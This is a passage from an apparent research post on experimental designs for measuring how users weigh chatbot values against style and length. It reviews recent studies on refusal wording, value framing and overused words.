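The surest way to separate values from style is to vary them independently. Suppose a user writes, "My brother wants to borrow money again. What should I say?" A chatbot could write a short and a long answer that put family loyalty first, and a short and a long answer that put the user's own interests first. Length and values are uncorrelated across these four answers. With this design, a regression on values alone in the opening example would correctly return 0 instead of −0.5.

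Context is harder to vary, because researchers can't change a real user's circumstances, such as how much debt they have. But they can ask for the relevant facts, such as whether the user can afford the loan, and have the chatbot write each answer both with and without those facts, which makes eight answers. They could also invite the same user back with a similar request after their circumstances have changed.

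Users should judge answers to their own requests, so that nobody has to guess what the asker needs. But people with different values would then be judging answers to different requests, so each user should also judge some requests that everyone sees, ideally about situations most people have been in. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider the gold standard to be assigning prompts and responses at random to a representative group of people.

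Researchers should put all the answers through the same rewriting process and have other readers check that the versions differ in values but not in accuracy or warmth. Length is still hard to isolate, because padding makes an answer worse and extra arguments change its substance. One solution is to include both long answers with padding and long answers with extra arguments.

The number of choices needed from each person is manageable. If every pair contrasts the two value positions, the standard error of a person's weight on that contrast is at least 2 / √n after n choices. Suppose people's weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, so that someone one standard deviation from neutral chooses their preferred position 62% of the time when all else is equal. Then

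reliability = 0.5² / (0.5² + 4 / n)

At best, 16 choices would give a reliability of 0.5 and 64 would give 0.8. If the shorter answer takes one position in half the pairs and the opposing position in the rest, the same choices also measure how much weight users give to length. Repeating some pairs in a later session would show whether each preference lasts.

### Recent experiments that come close

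No published experiment appears to combine all of these elements, but several include some. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied both the form of a refusal and the reason for the request. Each of the 480 participants made eight requests, half with a harmless motive and half with a harmful one. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might play a humorist compiling a book or someone who wanted to offend people. The chatbot either answered fully or gave one of four kinds of refusal: a flat refusal, an explanation, a safer alternative, or a vague partial answer that never said no.

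Participants liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Partial answers lowered ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did, and explanations and alternatives fell in between. The motive of the person they were playing made little difference overall, although participants playing someone with a harmful motive reacted more negatively to refusals.

This is good evidence that people respond to how a chatbot refuses. But a partial answer contains more information than a flat refusal, so style alone doesn't explain its advantage. Participants were also playing a role and saw each kind of refusal only once, so the experiment can't show whether some people consistently mind flat refusals more than others do.

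*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) tested refusals based on inability, which express no moral disapproval. When refusals were rare, explaining them raised average satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. Participants were still less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers. Better wording therefore helps, but people also care about getting an answer.

Other experiments vary either style or values. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), 158 people talked to a chatbot that gave feedback in one of three styles, including direct and polite. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed public spending with a chatbot that presented the same facts in either pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. The second experiment shows that researchers can change the values in a conversation while keeping the facts fixed, but it measured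 whether people changed their opinions, not which version they preferred. In both experiments, each participant experienced only one version, so neither can show which version an individual prefers.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) collected repeated choices from the same people, who compared versions of a text containing more or fewer of the words that language models tend to overuse. Overall, they chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time, but this average seems to combine people who liked the words with people who disliked them. The tendency to choose that version varied much more between people (a variance of 0.104) than between texts (0.006).
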